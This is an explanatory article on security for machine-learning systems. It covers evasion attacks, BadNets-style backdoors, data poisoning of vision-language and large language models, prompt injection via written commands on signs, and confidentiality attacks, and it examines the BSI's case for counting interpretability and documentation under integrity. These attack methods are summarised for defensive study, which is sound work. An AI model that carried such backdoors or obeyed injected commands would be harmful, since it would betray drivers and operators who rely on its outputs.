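# Interpretability, documentation and robustness as parts of IT security for machine-learning systems

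## The three classic security goals and how attacks on neural networks break them

Information security protects information, and the systems that store and process it, from people who would read it, change it or cut off access to it without permission. Since the 1970s, practitioners have organised the field around three security goals, the properties that defenders try to preserve against attack: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Engineers first defined these goals for files, databases and computer networks. Researchers have since applied them to machine learning, particularly to neural networks, which are used in image recognition, driver assistance and chatbots.

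The transfer works up to a point. Most known attacks on neural networks break one of the three goals in a recognisable way, but some fit badly. Three authors at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, argued that a full view of a network's integrity also has to take in its robustness, its interpretability and the documentation of how it came about. ("Connectionist" is an older word for AI of the neural-network kind.)

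### What the three goals mean

Berghoff and colleagues define confidentiality as the protection of data against unauthorised access. An attacker breaks it by, for instance, recovering patient records from a medical prediction system trained on them. Availability is the guarantee that people can always use services or data as intended. A spam filter loses it when it starts blocking legitimate mail. Integrity is the guarantee that data are complete, correct and free of tampering. An attacker breaks it by making an AI system produce a specific wrong output.

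The word "correct" in that last definition matters because other definitions leave it out. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2011) defines integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information. This includes authenticity (the information really comes from its stated source) and nonrepudiation (the sender cannot later deny having sent it). A file full of mistakes can have integrity under this definition, as long as nobody has altered it without permission.

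Some lists include more than three goals. *Deep Learning in Information Security* (Thaler, Menkovski and Petkovic, 2018) separates data integrity, where information and programs change only in authorised ways, from system integrity, where a system performs its intended function free from manipulation. It also lists privacy, authenticity and accountability (being able to trace an action to whoever did it). In 1998 the security specialist Donn Parker proposed six elements, adding possession, authenticity and utility to the classic three. A thief who steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN has taken possession of them, even if the envelope stays shut and the PIN stays secret. An encrypted file whose owner has lost the key is safe and intact but has no utility. For Parker, information has integrity if it is whole and unimpaired, even if it is incorrect, and truth belongs under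 authenticity.

### A program that nobody wrote

A programmer who builds a traffic-sign recogniser by hand writes rules such as "if the shape is an octagon and the colour is red, report a stop sign". Anyone who knows the programming language can check these rules. If a saboteur has added one, a reviewer can in principle find and delete it.

A neural network has no such lines. It is a mathematical function F_θ that turns an input x, here the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, here a probability for each type of sign. It computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function φ:

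a_i = φ(w_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

The symbol θ stands for the network's parameters, which are all its weights and biases. The developer supplies examples x_j with labels z_j and a loss function L, which measures how far the network's output is from the label. A training algorithm, rather than a person, then searches for the θ that makes the total loss, Σ L(F_θ(x_j), z_j), as small as possible.

VGG-16, an image-recognition network, has about 135 million parameters. A programmer can understand its training procedure and structure, but as Berghoff and colleagues point out, no human can directly translate the parameters into an explanation of how the network operates. If a saboteur has planted a rule in the network, it is mixed in with everything else those parameters encode.

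Training also checks only a small part of what an attacker can try. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three eight-bit colour values per pixel, takes up 1,204,224 bits, so there are 2^1,204,224 possible images. Photographs of traffic signs are a tiny fraction of these, and training covers only some of them. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning, describes the problem using learning theory. Training aims for a low expected loss, which is an average over the inputs that normally occur. A network can therefore score extremely well and still be badly wrong on inputs that hardly ever occur. This is tolerable when inputs arrive by chance, but an attacker can search for the ones the network gets wrong.

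### From planning to the road

Berghoff and colleagues use traffic-sign recognition as their recurring example. In one illustration, a recogniser correctly classifies ordinary stop signs and speed-limit-100 signs, but it classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed limit of 100. An attacker can intervene at several points in the life cycle of such a system.

During planning, the developers decide which signs will appear in front of the camera, how accurate the recogniser must be, how it should handle unusual or malicious inputs, and how much time and computing power it may use. They also choose a type of model. They often start from a network that someone else has trained on a large general dataset, and the recogniser may inherit that network's flaws.

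Next, the developers collect and label photographs themselves or take over an existing dataset, which is cheaper but riskier. Even without an attacker, as many as 30% of the labels in a dataset may be wrong, so a few odd ones do not stand out. An attacker can use this to slip in some photographs of stop signs with yellow sticky notes on them, labelled "speed limit 100".

Training turns the data into parameters. It often takes place on rented machines, and someone with access to them can alter the data, the algorithm's settings or the parameters. An attacker can also retrain a finished network to misbehave when it receives a chosen signal, without seeing the original data.

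The developers test the recogniser by measuring its accuracy on photographs they have kept back. This provides evidence only about typical inputs, so the doctored recogniser passes unless those photographs happen to include stop signs with yellow notes.

Finally, the recogniser operates as part of a car. It receives images from a camera and sends its output to the dashboard or to the software that controls speed. An attacker may no longer be able to access the data or the parameters, but can still alter a road sign, since anyone can walk up to one.

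### Integrity: fooling a sound network

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. In the classic version, the change is too small for a person to notice.

The fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest recipes, shows how little work this takes. Training uses calculus to find out how the loss changes when a parameter changes. The attacker uses the same calculus to find out how the loss changes when a pixel changes, and then moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction makes things worse:

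x* = x + ε · sign(∇_x J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, y the correct label and ∇_x the gradient with respect to the pixels. Papernot and colleagues report that a network whose performance on handwritten digits was close to the best of its time misclassified 89.4% of the images this method produced. Slower methods also let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network gives. One of them produced the chosen answer 97% of the time, altering on average 4% of the features of a digit image.

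An attacker on the road cannot set pixel values, so the attack has to work despite dirt on the lens and changes in distance, viewing angle and light. Researchers therefore optimise a sticker or poster over many simulated views. They also let the change be visible, since few passers-by would be suspicious of a scuffed sign. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) still describes sign recognisers as vulnerable to cast shadows, interfering natural light and printed patches, and observes that defences against one of these often make a network more vulnerable to another.

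The best evidence so far on whether such attacks would work on cars that people drive is mixed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four commercial car models from leading brands against published attacks that make a sign undetectable. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, but worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

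Much of the difference seems to come from a design choice outside the network. Once one of these cars has detected a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the detector every time it could recognise the sign, whereas one who wants to make a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. If, for simplicity, there are ten independent detection attempts, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time on each attempt succeeds overall with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10% of the time on each attempt succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Real detection attempts are not independent, but the asymmetry remains. When Wang and colleagues re-scored older hiding attacks with the memory taken into account, the success rates of some fell from between 50 and 90% to 6.6%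 or less.

### Integrity: corrupting what the network learns

Poisoning means altering the training data, or a model during training, to change what the model learns. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to give wrong outputs for particular inputs. A backdoor is more flexible. It is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as the yellow sticky note.

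The BSI example is based on a real experiment. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used a standard detection network and 8,612 images of American traffic signs, sorted into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They pasted a small picture onto copies of some training images, relabelled the altered stop signs as "speed limit", and trained the network as usual. They tried three such pictures as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note.

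| Network | Average accuracy, clean signs | Accuracy, clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest baseline | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

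Gu and colleagues conclude from the averages that a backdoored network would pass validation, which is true if the customer checks only the average. But in the network backdoored with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell by twelve percentage points, and a tester who compared the classes one by one might have wondered why. That comparison requires an honestly trained network as a baseline, which a customer who has paid someone else to do the training usually does not have.

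Backdoors can also survive retraining for a new task. In another experiment, a "customer" downloaded a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network retrained from a clean original. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean network. When the experimenters amplified the backdoor twentyfold before handing the network over, accuracy with the trigger fell to 45.1%, but accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

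Some newer driving software has the same weakness. It uses vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by graffiti that is generated to blend into a street scene. With 10% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 90% of the time, and the backdoor never activated by accident. The tampered model scored slightly better on a standard measure of text quality on clean tasks, so a defender watching for a drop in performance would not have noticed the backdoor.

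Ten per cent is a lot of data for an outsider to plant, but for large language models the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to compromise models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest.

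### Integrity: instructions in the input

Prompt injection is an attack that arrived with language models and needs neither gradients nor access to training. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model processes, and the model follows them. This is possible because the model receives its operator's instructions and outside data in one stream and has no reliable way to separate them. An injection is indirect when the text comes from a source other than the user, such as a web page or an e-mail.

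Attackers can also put commands on street signs. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find the most effective wording and appearance for misleading written commands, then placed them in view of models that steer vehicles and drones. They tested the attack on emergency drone landing, autonomous driving, aerial object tracking and a real robotic vehicle, and it outperformed earlier attacks in every case. Older sign recognisers can mistake one sign for another, but a vision-language model can also fail after reading a false sign correctly, because it may follow the command.

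### Availability, and where it runs into integrity

An attacker who wants to make a system useless, and does not care which mistakes it makes, can poison the training data indiscriminately. Random damage is inefficient. In one experiment that Papernot and colleagues describe, the attacker had to flip about 40% of the labels at random to degrade a simple two-class model, or about 30% when choosing the examples the model classified with the most confidence. If an attacker can alter a share β of the training examples, no learning algorithm is guaranteed to get its error down to ε unless β ≤ ε/(1 + ε). For an error of 10%, the attacker must control no more than about 9% of the data.

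An ordinary accuracy test reveals poisoning that ruins a model's performance across all classes. A more careful attacker might ruin performance only on stop signs, which make up so little of the test set that the average accuracy barely changes.

Energy-latency attacks leave the training data unchanged and instead use inputs that drive up the computing time or electricity a model needs. A language model, for example, does more work the longer its answer is, so an input that provokes very long answers ties up the machine. Delay can also make a correct answer nearly useless, for instance when a car's model responds only after the car has passed a junction. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that attackers need only be able to send queries, and that such attacks exist for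 both image and language models.

The distinction between availability and integrity is less firm than it looks in these examples. Papernot and colleagues call availability "ill defined for a model in isolation". A model by itself is a function, and only the system around it can be available or unavailable. In a footnote to the preprint of their article, Berghoff and colleagues concede that the field uses both words slightly oddly, since the common attacks on availability result from large-scale violations of the integrity of a system's outputs.

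A spam filter shows how integrity and availability overlap. Blocking one legitimate message is a failure of integrity, but if the filter blocks thousands, people can no longer use their mail, and the same failure counts as a loss of availability. The NIST taxonomy accordingly lists data poisoning under both goals. The difference in scale still matters to a defender, because testing reveals mass failure but not a backdoor. But both attacks tamper with the training data, so keeping outsiders from changing it helps against both. Energy-latency attacks are a clearer case of lost availability, since the service can fail even when every output is correct.

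Integrity is also hard to define for neural networks. When a sticker fools an intact image recogniser, the files and parameters are unchanged, and the camera has accurately recorded what was in front of it. If integrity means only that information has not been improperly modified, it is a stretch to call this a violation, and even more of one under Parker's definition, which does not require correctness. Machine-learning researchers avoid the difficulty by looking at the result. Papernot and colleagues count anything that induces outputs or behaviour of the attacker's choosing as an attack on integrity. This is close to what Thaler and colleagues call system integrity, and it is a sensible choice, because it makes no difference to a driver whether the fault lies in a file or on a signpost. But it makes integrity a much broader guarantee, and one that is harder to verify. Checking that a file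 is unchanged takes a fraction of a second, whereas nobody can test a network on all 2^1,204,224 possible images to confirm that it is right about each one.

### Confidentiality: what a model gives away

A trained model retains some information about its training data and can leak it. In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a person's record and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones, so unusually high confidence on a record suggests that it was in the training set. If the model predicts outcomes for patients with a certain disease, learning that a person's record was in the training set reveals that person's diagnosis.

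Training-data extraction recovers the data themselves, for instance by getting a language model to reproduce passages it has memorised. In a related attack, the adversary knows part of a record and uses the model to infer the most likely remainder. Encrypting the data during training does not prevent these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues explain that even if a developer keeps the data secret throughout training, an attacker can still extract them just by querying the finished model. They add that people in the field tend to use "privacy" for what is called "confidentiality" in traditional security, and that the word covers secrets about the model as well as secrets about people.

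In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs and training a copy on the pairs. The theft is itself a loss to a company that has spent heavily on training. For a traffic-sign recogniser, whose training photographs are hardly sensitive, the greater worry is that an attacker with a good copy can use it to work out adversarial examples on their own computer.

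### What the attacker knows

The danger of each attack depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything: the network's structure, its parameters, its training data and any defences the developer has added. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows next to nothing and can at most send inputs and look at outputs. The cases in between are called gray-box. Authors draw these lines differently. Berghoff and colleagues call some attacks gray-box that others would call black-box, because they hold that an attacker always has some idea of how such a system works.

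The fast gradient sign method needs a network's gradient, but an attacker can often use it without white-box access to the victim's model. The attacker gathers images similar to those the victim probably trained on, labels them (if possible by querying the victim's model), and trains a surrogate network whose gradients are available. Adversarial examples that fool the surrogate will often fool the victim's model too, even when the two networks are of different types. Researchers call this transferability. It is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues used this surrogate method in their tests on commercial cars, and most of the tests failed.

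Cryptographers long ago stopped relying on secret designs. Kerckhoffs's principle, from the nineteenth century, holds that a defence must work even when the enemy knows its design. Designs leak, employees change jobs, and anyone who buys the product can take it apart. Papernot and colleagues give the example of models compressed to run on smartphones, which the phone's owner may be able to reverse-engineer. A defence that depends on secrecy also cannot undergo public scrutiny, so its developer never finds out how good it is. Berghoff and colleagues therefore ask that defences for neural networks hold up against an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

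The principle is easier to follow in cryptography, because the designer can keep a short key secret and publish the rest. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of a key. Its parameters come closest, but an attacker may be able to copy the network's behaviour through ordinary queries. The owner of a stolen network also has to train a new one, whereas a stolen key can be replaced in seconds. Because of transferability, adversarial examples made for the old network may well work on its replacement.

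## The case for adding interpretability, documentation and robustness to integrity

An owner who cannot keep a network secret or test it on every input needs other reasons to believe that it is sound and that nobody has tampered with it. Berghoff and colleagues look for these in robustness, interpretability and documentation. Robustness is how reliably a model gives correct outputs when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker. Interpretability is how well a person can understand why the model gives its outputs. Documentation can mean a provenance record, which traces where data and models came from and uses hashes and signatures to expose later changes, or a description in the developers' own words.

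### The argument in five steps

Their reasoning runs through several parts of the article. Put together, it goes like this:

1. A network accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could test.
2. Training fixes the network's decision boundaries, where its output flips from one class to another, only approximately. A small change can carry an input across a boundary at a point that no test visited. A good test score is therefore weak evidence about altered inputs, and an assessor has to examine robustness separately.
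3. Nobody can read a network's parameters as a programmer reads code, so an assessor can notice tampering only when the network behaves wrongly.
4. A backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary data intact, so the assessor may never see the wrong behaviour.
5. To find out whether someone has tampered with the network, the assessor must either look inside it, which requires interpretability, or establish how its developers made it, which requires documentation.

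For the first step, Berghoff and colleagues compare four well-known networks:

| Network | Task | Possible inputs | Parameters | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | 2^6,272 | about 60,000 | 7 |
| VGG-16 | Object recognition | 2^1,204,224 | about 135 million | 16 |
| ResNet-152 | Object recognition | 2^1,204,224 | about 60 million | 152 |
| BERT | Language processing | at most 2^7,680 | about 345 million | 24 |

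LeNet-5 is very small by today's standards. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with eight bits each, or 6,272 bits in total, but the number of possible images has 1,889 digits. A machine checking a billion images every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27 of them.

However, the number of possible inputs proves less on its own than it seems to. A word processor also accepts more possible files than anyone could test, yet people trust it, partly because programmers can read its code and reason about whole ranges of files at once. The first step therefore depends on the third. Being unable to test a network exhaustively matters so much because nobody can read the network either. A mathematical proof that a network's output stays the same across a region of inputs would avoid both problems. Berghoff and colleagues include such proofs among their remedies,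 but in 2020 they found few that were usable in practice.

The second step rests on the difference between the true boundary separating stop signs from everything else and the boundary that the network has learned. Adversarial examples lie in the gaps between the two. Berghoff and colleagues compare this with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that people see as facing in one of two directions, and a slight change to the drawing can determine which one they see. An attacker can change any of the 150,528 colour values in an image for VGG-16. With so many directions to move in, there is almost always a gap close by, even though the gaps look small and easy to avoid in a two-dimensional sketch.

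The average accuracy in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign experiment supports the fourth step, but one of the backdoored networks did noticeably worse on ordinary speed-limit signs.

Berghoff and colleagues also suggest an option that the choice in the fifth step leaves out, which is to use training data that a trustworthy party has certified. This mostly moves the problem to the certifying party, which needs its own way of knowing that the data are clean. Taking a hash of the finished network (a short fingerprint computed from its file) is not enough either. A matching hash shows only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash, so it will still match if the backdoor was already there.

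### Part of integrity, a means to it, or evidence for it

Berghoff and colleagues call the three properties "important related aspects" of integrity but do not specify the relation. There are at least three possibilities: robustness, interpretability or documentation could be part of a network's integrity, a means of protecting it, or evidence about it. For a letter in the post, integrity means that the text is unaltered, a locked mailbag helps protect that integrity, and an unbroken wax seal is evidence that it has survived.

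The case for inclusion in integrity is strongest for robustness against attackers. The BSI definition of integrity includes correctness, so robustness against attackers is the integrity of the outputs under attack. Under the U.S. Code's narrower definition, it would be a separate property.

The claim is weaker for robustness to unusual inputs, such as a sign half covered in snow, because the classic security goals are about attackers and there is no attacker in that case. The BSI paper uses one word for both kinds of robustness, but it describes non-malicious inputs that differ from the training data as a safety risk.

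The text supports treating interpretability as evidence of integrity. The authors object to unreadable networks because a defender cannot detect an attack by inspecting the model. They hope that explanation methods will help to find weaknesses and develop better-targeted defences, which would also make interpretability an indirect means to integrity. Nothing they write makes it a part of integrity, and it is hard to see how it could be. A network may be free of tampering and right about every input even if nobody understands it, and a saboteur may have written one of the rules in a short, easily understood list.

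Documentation is partly evidence of integrity and partly a means to it. A protected record of the data, the training settings and the intermediate results lets an outsider check the work afterwards. Berghoff and colleagues write that it can prove "with high probability" that nobody poisoned the data, provided that the source of the data is trustworthy and the checker has at least a sample of the original data and can verify intermediate results. The signatures that protect the record are also a means to integrity, since they make it harder to alter anything unnoticed during development. Berghoff and colleagues also want developers to add comments justifying each step, but these are weaker evidence, because a dishonest developer can write them as easily as an honest one. Documentation is not a part of integrity either, because destroying the records would not change whether the network is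 sound or corrupt.

If its steps hold, the argument shows that an assessor who looks only at file hashes and test scores has too little evidence to judge a network's integrity. This is a substantial claim, but it does not establish three new security goals. Nor does the paper say that it does; it says an assessor has to consider these aspects "besides" the three existing goals. The value of interpretability and documentation therefore depends on how reliable they are. A misleading explanation or a forged record could leave an assessor worse off than having no explanation or record.

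### Scope and reservations

The article focuses on integrity because it treats threats to integrity as the most relevant in computer vision, its intended field. It largely leaves aside confidentiality and availability. A diagram in the article shows the three classic goals among many other aspects of AI security, with a red line around integrity, robustness, interpretability and documentation. According to its caption, the diagram is incomplete and its terms are ambiguous because the disciplines involved have no common definitions. The choice of interpretability, documentation and robustness thus reflects the article's focus, and the article does not try to show that no other properties belong on the list.

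They were also cautious about the tools. Research on explaining deep networks had begun only around 2015, and they doubted that any single method would suit every case. They also knew that an attacker could completely change an explanation without changing the network's output, and the BSI expressed further doubts about explanations in 2025. They knew of no general defence that reliably withstood an adaptive attacker, and methods for finding poisoned training examples came without formal guarantees. They were unsure whether anyone could ever formally certify that an arbitrary AI system works correctly, and suggested something like a driving test instead.

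Systems that keep learning after release are harder to assess, because any finding about robustness or correctness applies to one version of the model and may be obsolete after the next update. The assessor would have to repeat the work at regular checkpoints, which could be expensive. Continued learning would also give attackers new chances to insert poisoned data.

### Smaller models and smaller modules

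When a network is too complex to interpret, one remedy is to use a simpler model. As a rule of thumb, Berghoff and colleagues recommend the least complex model that solves the task well enough. For tables of data, as in finance or health care, this can be a decision tree or a list of if-then rules, and they report that such models do better than complex networks in most of these cases. For images and speech, they see no simple model that can compete, so a developer has to give up some performance or some interpretability.

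A smaller model is easier to inspect, and mathematical proofs about it are more feasible, but it is no easier to test exhaustively unless the developer also shrinks the input. For example, ResNet-152 has fewer than half as many parameters as VGG-16, but the table of input spaces shows that both accept the same number of possible images.

They also propose dividing a system into modules, each small enough to check. In a traffic-sign recogniser, for example, one module might identify the shape of a sign and another read the number on it, with a hand-written rule that an octagon is never a speed limit. An attacker with a yellow sticky note would then have to corrupt both modules. Modules also help with data protection, because developers who must delete someone's data need to replace only the module trained on that data.

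Checking each module separately, however, does not show how the modules behave together. If the shape module passes a cut-out image of the sign to the number module, a mistake by the shape module gives the number module an unusual input. The white paper *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) notes in a footnote that a developer has to weigh the complexity of one large model against that of a network of small ones.

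### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Much of the BSI's case for simple models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who draws a stronger conclusion. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build models whose own workings people can follow, rather than build opaque models and explain them afterwards.

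Rudin's main objection to a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after training, is that it cannot be entirely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model in every respect would be the model, and nobody would need the original. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Rudin writes about courts and hospitals, but her objection matters even more for backdoors. Triggers are so rare in ordinary data that an explanation could agree with the model on almost every normal input and still miss the backdoor.

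Explanations can also give too little information to be useful. A saliency map highlights the pixels that mattered to a network's decision. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog produces essentially the same map for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The map shows which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

Rudin turns the search for a readable model into an optimisation problem. Among a family of logical models F, such as rule lists, the algorithm looks for the model f that makes this sum as small as possible:

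(share of training examples that f misclassifies) + λ · size(f)

λ sets the penalty for complexity. With λ = 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. This is close to a formal version of the BSI rule of thumb, except that Rudin penalises complexity, while Berghoff and colleagues set a required performance and then minimise complexity.

An algorithm called CORELS solves a problem of this kind. Using data from Broward County, Florida, it took under a minute to find three rules that predict whether a person will be arrested within two years, based on age, sex and prior offences. Rudin reports that the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, which takes in more than 130 factors. The number of factors also matters for integrity, in the sense of correct data. If 1% of questionnaire entries are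 wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of those with three entries.

But COMPAS is a weak comparison for this purpose. As Rudin points out, experts designed it by hand, and it is opaque mainly because the company keeps it secret. Her better evidence comes from comparisons of learning algorithms on the same data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, while being able to interpret the results and reprocess the data led to significant improvements.

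Rudin also gives a general reason to expect accurate, readable models to exist. For a given dataset, the models nearly as accurate as the best one form what she calls the Rashomon set. If many very different models perform about equally well, this set is large and probably includes at least one model that people can understand. Rudin acknowledges that the argument is only plausible by writing "if this theory holds". It is strongest when data are limited and the features already mean something, such as age or income. It is weaker for images, because a single pixel means nothing on its own.

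She suggests two possible mandates for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would ban opaque models wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder mandate would suit the BSI position well, because an assessor needs to know how simpler models performed to judge whether a developer has chosen the least complex adequate one.

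Critics have objected both to the case for interpretable models and to the word "interpretable". *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that many real problems have no adequate interpretable model, and that a doctor may be obliged to use whatever gives patients the best outcomes on average. *No silver bullet*, a reply to the case for interpretable models, objects that nobody has a rigorous definition of the term and that even supposedly interpretable models need explaining. Rudin agrees that there can be no all-purpose definition, but thinks each field can settle on its own definition. The lack of a general definition is awkward for certification, because a certifier needs to know what counts as passing.

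Readable models might also help attackers. *Towards Security Threats of Deep Learning Systems* (He, Meng and colleagues, 2019) points out that attackers who understand a model can design more targeted attacks and skip inputs that a defender has proved safe. Rudin answers a similar worry by arguing that people can game a system only if it measures the wrong thing, so someone who improves a well-designed credit score has become more creditworthy. That argument doesn't cover attacks such as putting a sticker on a stop sign to fool a model, because the sticker doesn't improve anything the model should measure. Kerckhoffs's principle is a better reply. If a defender must assume that the attacker already knows the model, making it readable reveals little that the defender could have relied on keeping secret.

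### The trade-off in vision

Rudin disagrees with Berghoff and colleagues at the BSI about images, partly because they have different models in mind. Berghoff and colleagues compare neural networks with decision trees and rule lists, which are very poor at recognising photographs. Rudin proposes changing the neural network itself, and her research group does this by adding a layer of prototypes, which are typical parts of training images, such as a particular bird's head or feathers. To classify a new photograph, the network measures how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and adds up the evidence for each species. The comparison that a person sees is therefore part of the actual computation. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones from which her colleagues derived them.

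More recent results come from concept bottleneck models, which score an image on named concepts, such as "striped wing", then choose a class from those scores alone. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) compared them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads an image network's internal numbers directly. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, their concept model reached 85.47% accuracy and the probe 91.30%. The gap was wider on a harder set of scenes (35.44% against 47.33%). With the strongest image network they tried, it nearly disappeared on the 100-class set (96.14% against 96.56%). Better networks seem to reduce the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model, at least on clean images of everyday things.

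An accurate concept model is not necessarily an interpretable one, however. Tapli and colleagues found that many recent designs compute the concept scores by multiplying the image network's output f(x) by one table of weights, W_c, and then compute the class by multiplying the scores by another, W_f. The two steps collapse into one:

W_f · W_c · f(x) = W · f(x)

The concepts cancel out of the calculation, and such models still scored over 85% when the researchers replaced the concept names with random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. After the researchers added a non-linear step to the part that computes the concept scores, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points, as they should. Anyone who had taken the earlier models' labels as evidence of how they worked would have been misled, even without an attacker.

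A readable layer also does not make a model robust. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) tested three concept models on images with faults that real cameras might produce, such as noise and dead pixels. At the harshest setting, average accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell from at least 70% to between 27 and 35%. The highest-ranked concept changed in 82 to 91% of images. Even at a medium setting, scattered noise made one model label a cockatoo an egret, though the bird was still plainly visible. The models still produced explanations, so a user had no obvious sign that anything was wrong. A linear probe was more accurate than all three models on both clean and damaged images. Retraining the models on only their most stable concepts recovered 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet at the medium setting.

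These faults were random, but an attacker can also target the explanation directly, as *Birds look like cars* (2025) shows for prototype networks. During training, such a network replaces each prototype with the closest matching patch from a training image. An attacker with full access can substitute other pictures at this stage, so that a person can no longer learn anything useful from the prototypes.

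Finding backdoors this way is also difficult because both designs put a readable layer on top of an image network that remains unreadable. In the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, that network has about 86 million parameters. If it contained a backdoor, the readable layer might indicate that a stop sign with a sticky note strongly resembles a speed-limit sign. That would accurately describe the last step of the computation, but the cause would be in the unreadable network.

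### From integrity to auditability

The white paper grew out of an October 2020 workshop that brought together the BSI, the Fraunhofer HHI research institute, TÜV inspection companies and their association, universities and industry. It addresses what an auditor would need in order to approve an AI system. Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues therefore treat interpretability more as a tool for auditors than as a desirable property of a model.

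Where existing standards do not fit, they recommend a scheme called Claims, Arguments, Evidence. A developer might claim that a traffic-sign recogniser contains no backdoor. The evidence could include a signed record of the training data and a scan of the network's internal activity, and the argument would have to explain why these support the claim. In an extended version, the auditor also looks for counterclaims, such as that someone poisoned the photographs before the supplier signed them. The scheme uses both documentation and interpretability as evidence. It also exposes gaps in that evidence, because a record that begins with the supplier's signature cannot show whether the photographs were poisoned earlier.

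The white paper treats robustness with more scepticism than it received in 2020. Mathematicians can usually prove only pointwise robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular image will not alter the output. An auditor would need the same assurance for every future image, which is unachievable in most applications. The white paper also describes failures on noisy inputs and failures under attack as two forms of the same weakness. If this is correct, safety and security are harder to separate for robustness than the classic goals suggest.

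The 2020 article described one trade-off, between interpretability and performance. The white paper lists several. More complex models are harder to interpret and to defend, and stronger defences often lower ordinary performance. Auditors want full access to a model, while its owner wants to protect a trade secret. Ready-made models save money but may contain hidden backdoors. The white paper recommends limiting the task and the model's complexity where possible, and starting with a few critical uses before writing general standards. In 2021 its contributors knew of no adequate criteria or tools that were generally applicable.

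Similar groupings have since appeared in other work, though they may not have come from the BSI. They differ in how they relate these properties to security. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, counts robustness and interpretability among the dimensions of "intrinsic security", and so as parts of security itself. *AI Security Map* (2025) places explainability outside the three classic goals but links it to integrity and includes attacks on explainability among the threats. This makes explainability close to a security goal in its own right, since a security goal is a property that attackers try to break. *How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) uses interpretability, robustness against attackers and the handling of supply-chain risks as criteria for assurance, which is nearer to the evidence reading.

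Others define integrity more narrowly. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in advanced AI systems, defines it as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Under this definition, a backdoor violates integrity but a sticker on a road sign does not.

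## The case for keeping three goals and treating the other properties separately

The main alternative to the BSI view is that confidentiality, integrity and availability are the only goals of security. On this view, the other properties are separate, though they may be worth having for their own sake or because they protect those three goals. Someone who defines integrity narrowly has little reason to extend it to interpretability or documentation.

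### What attackers want

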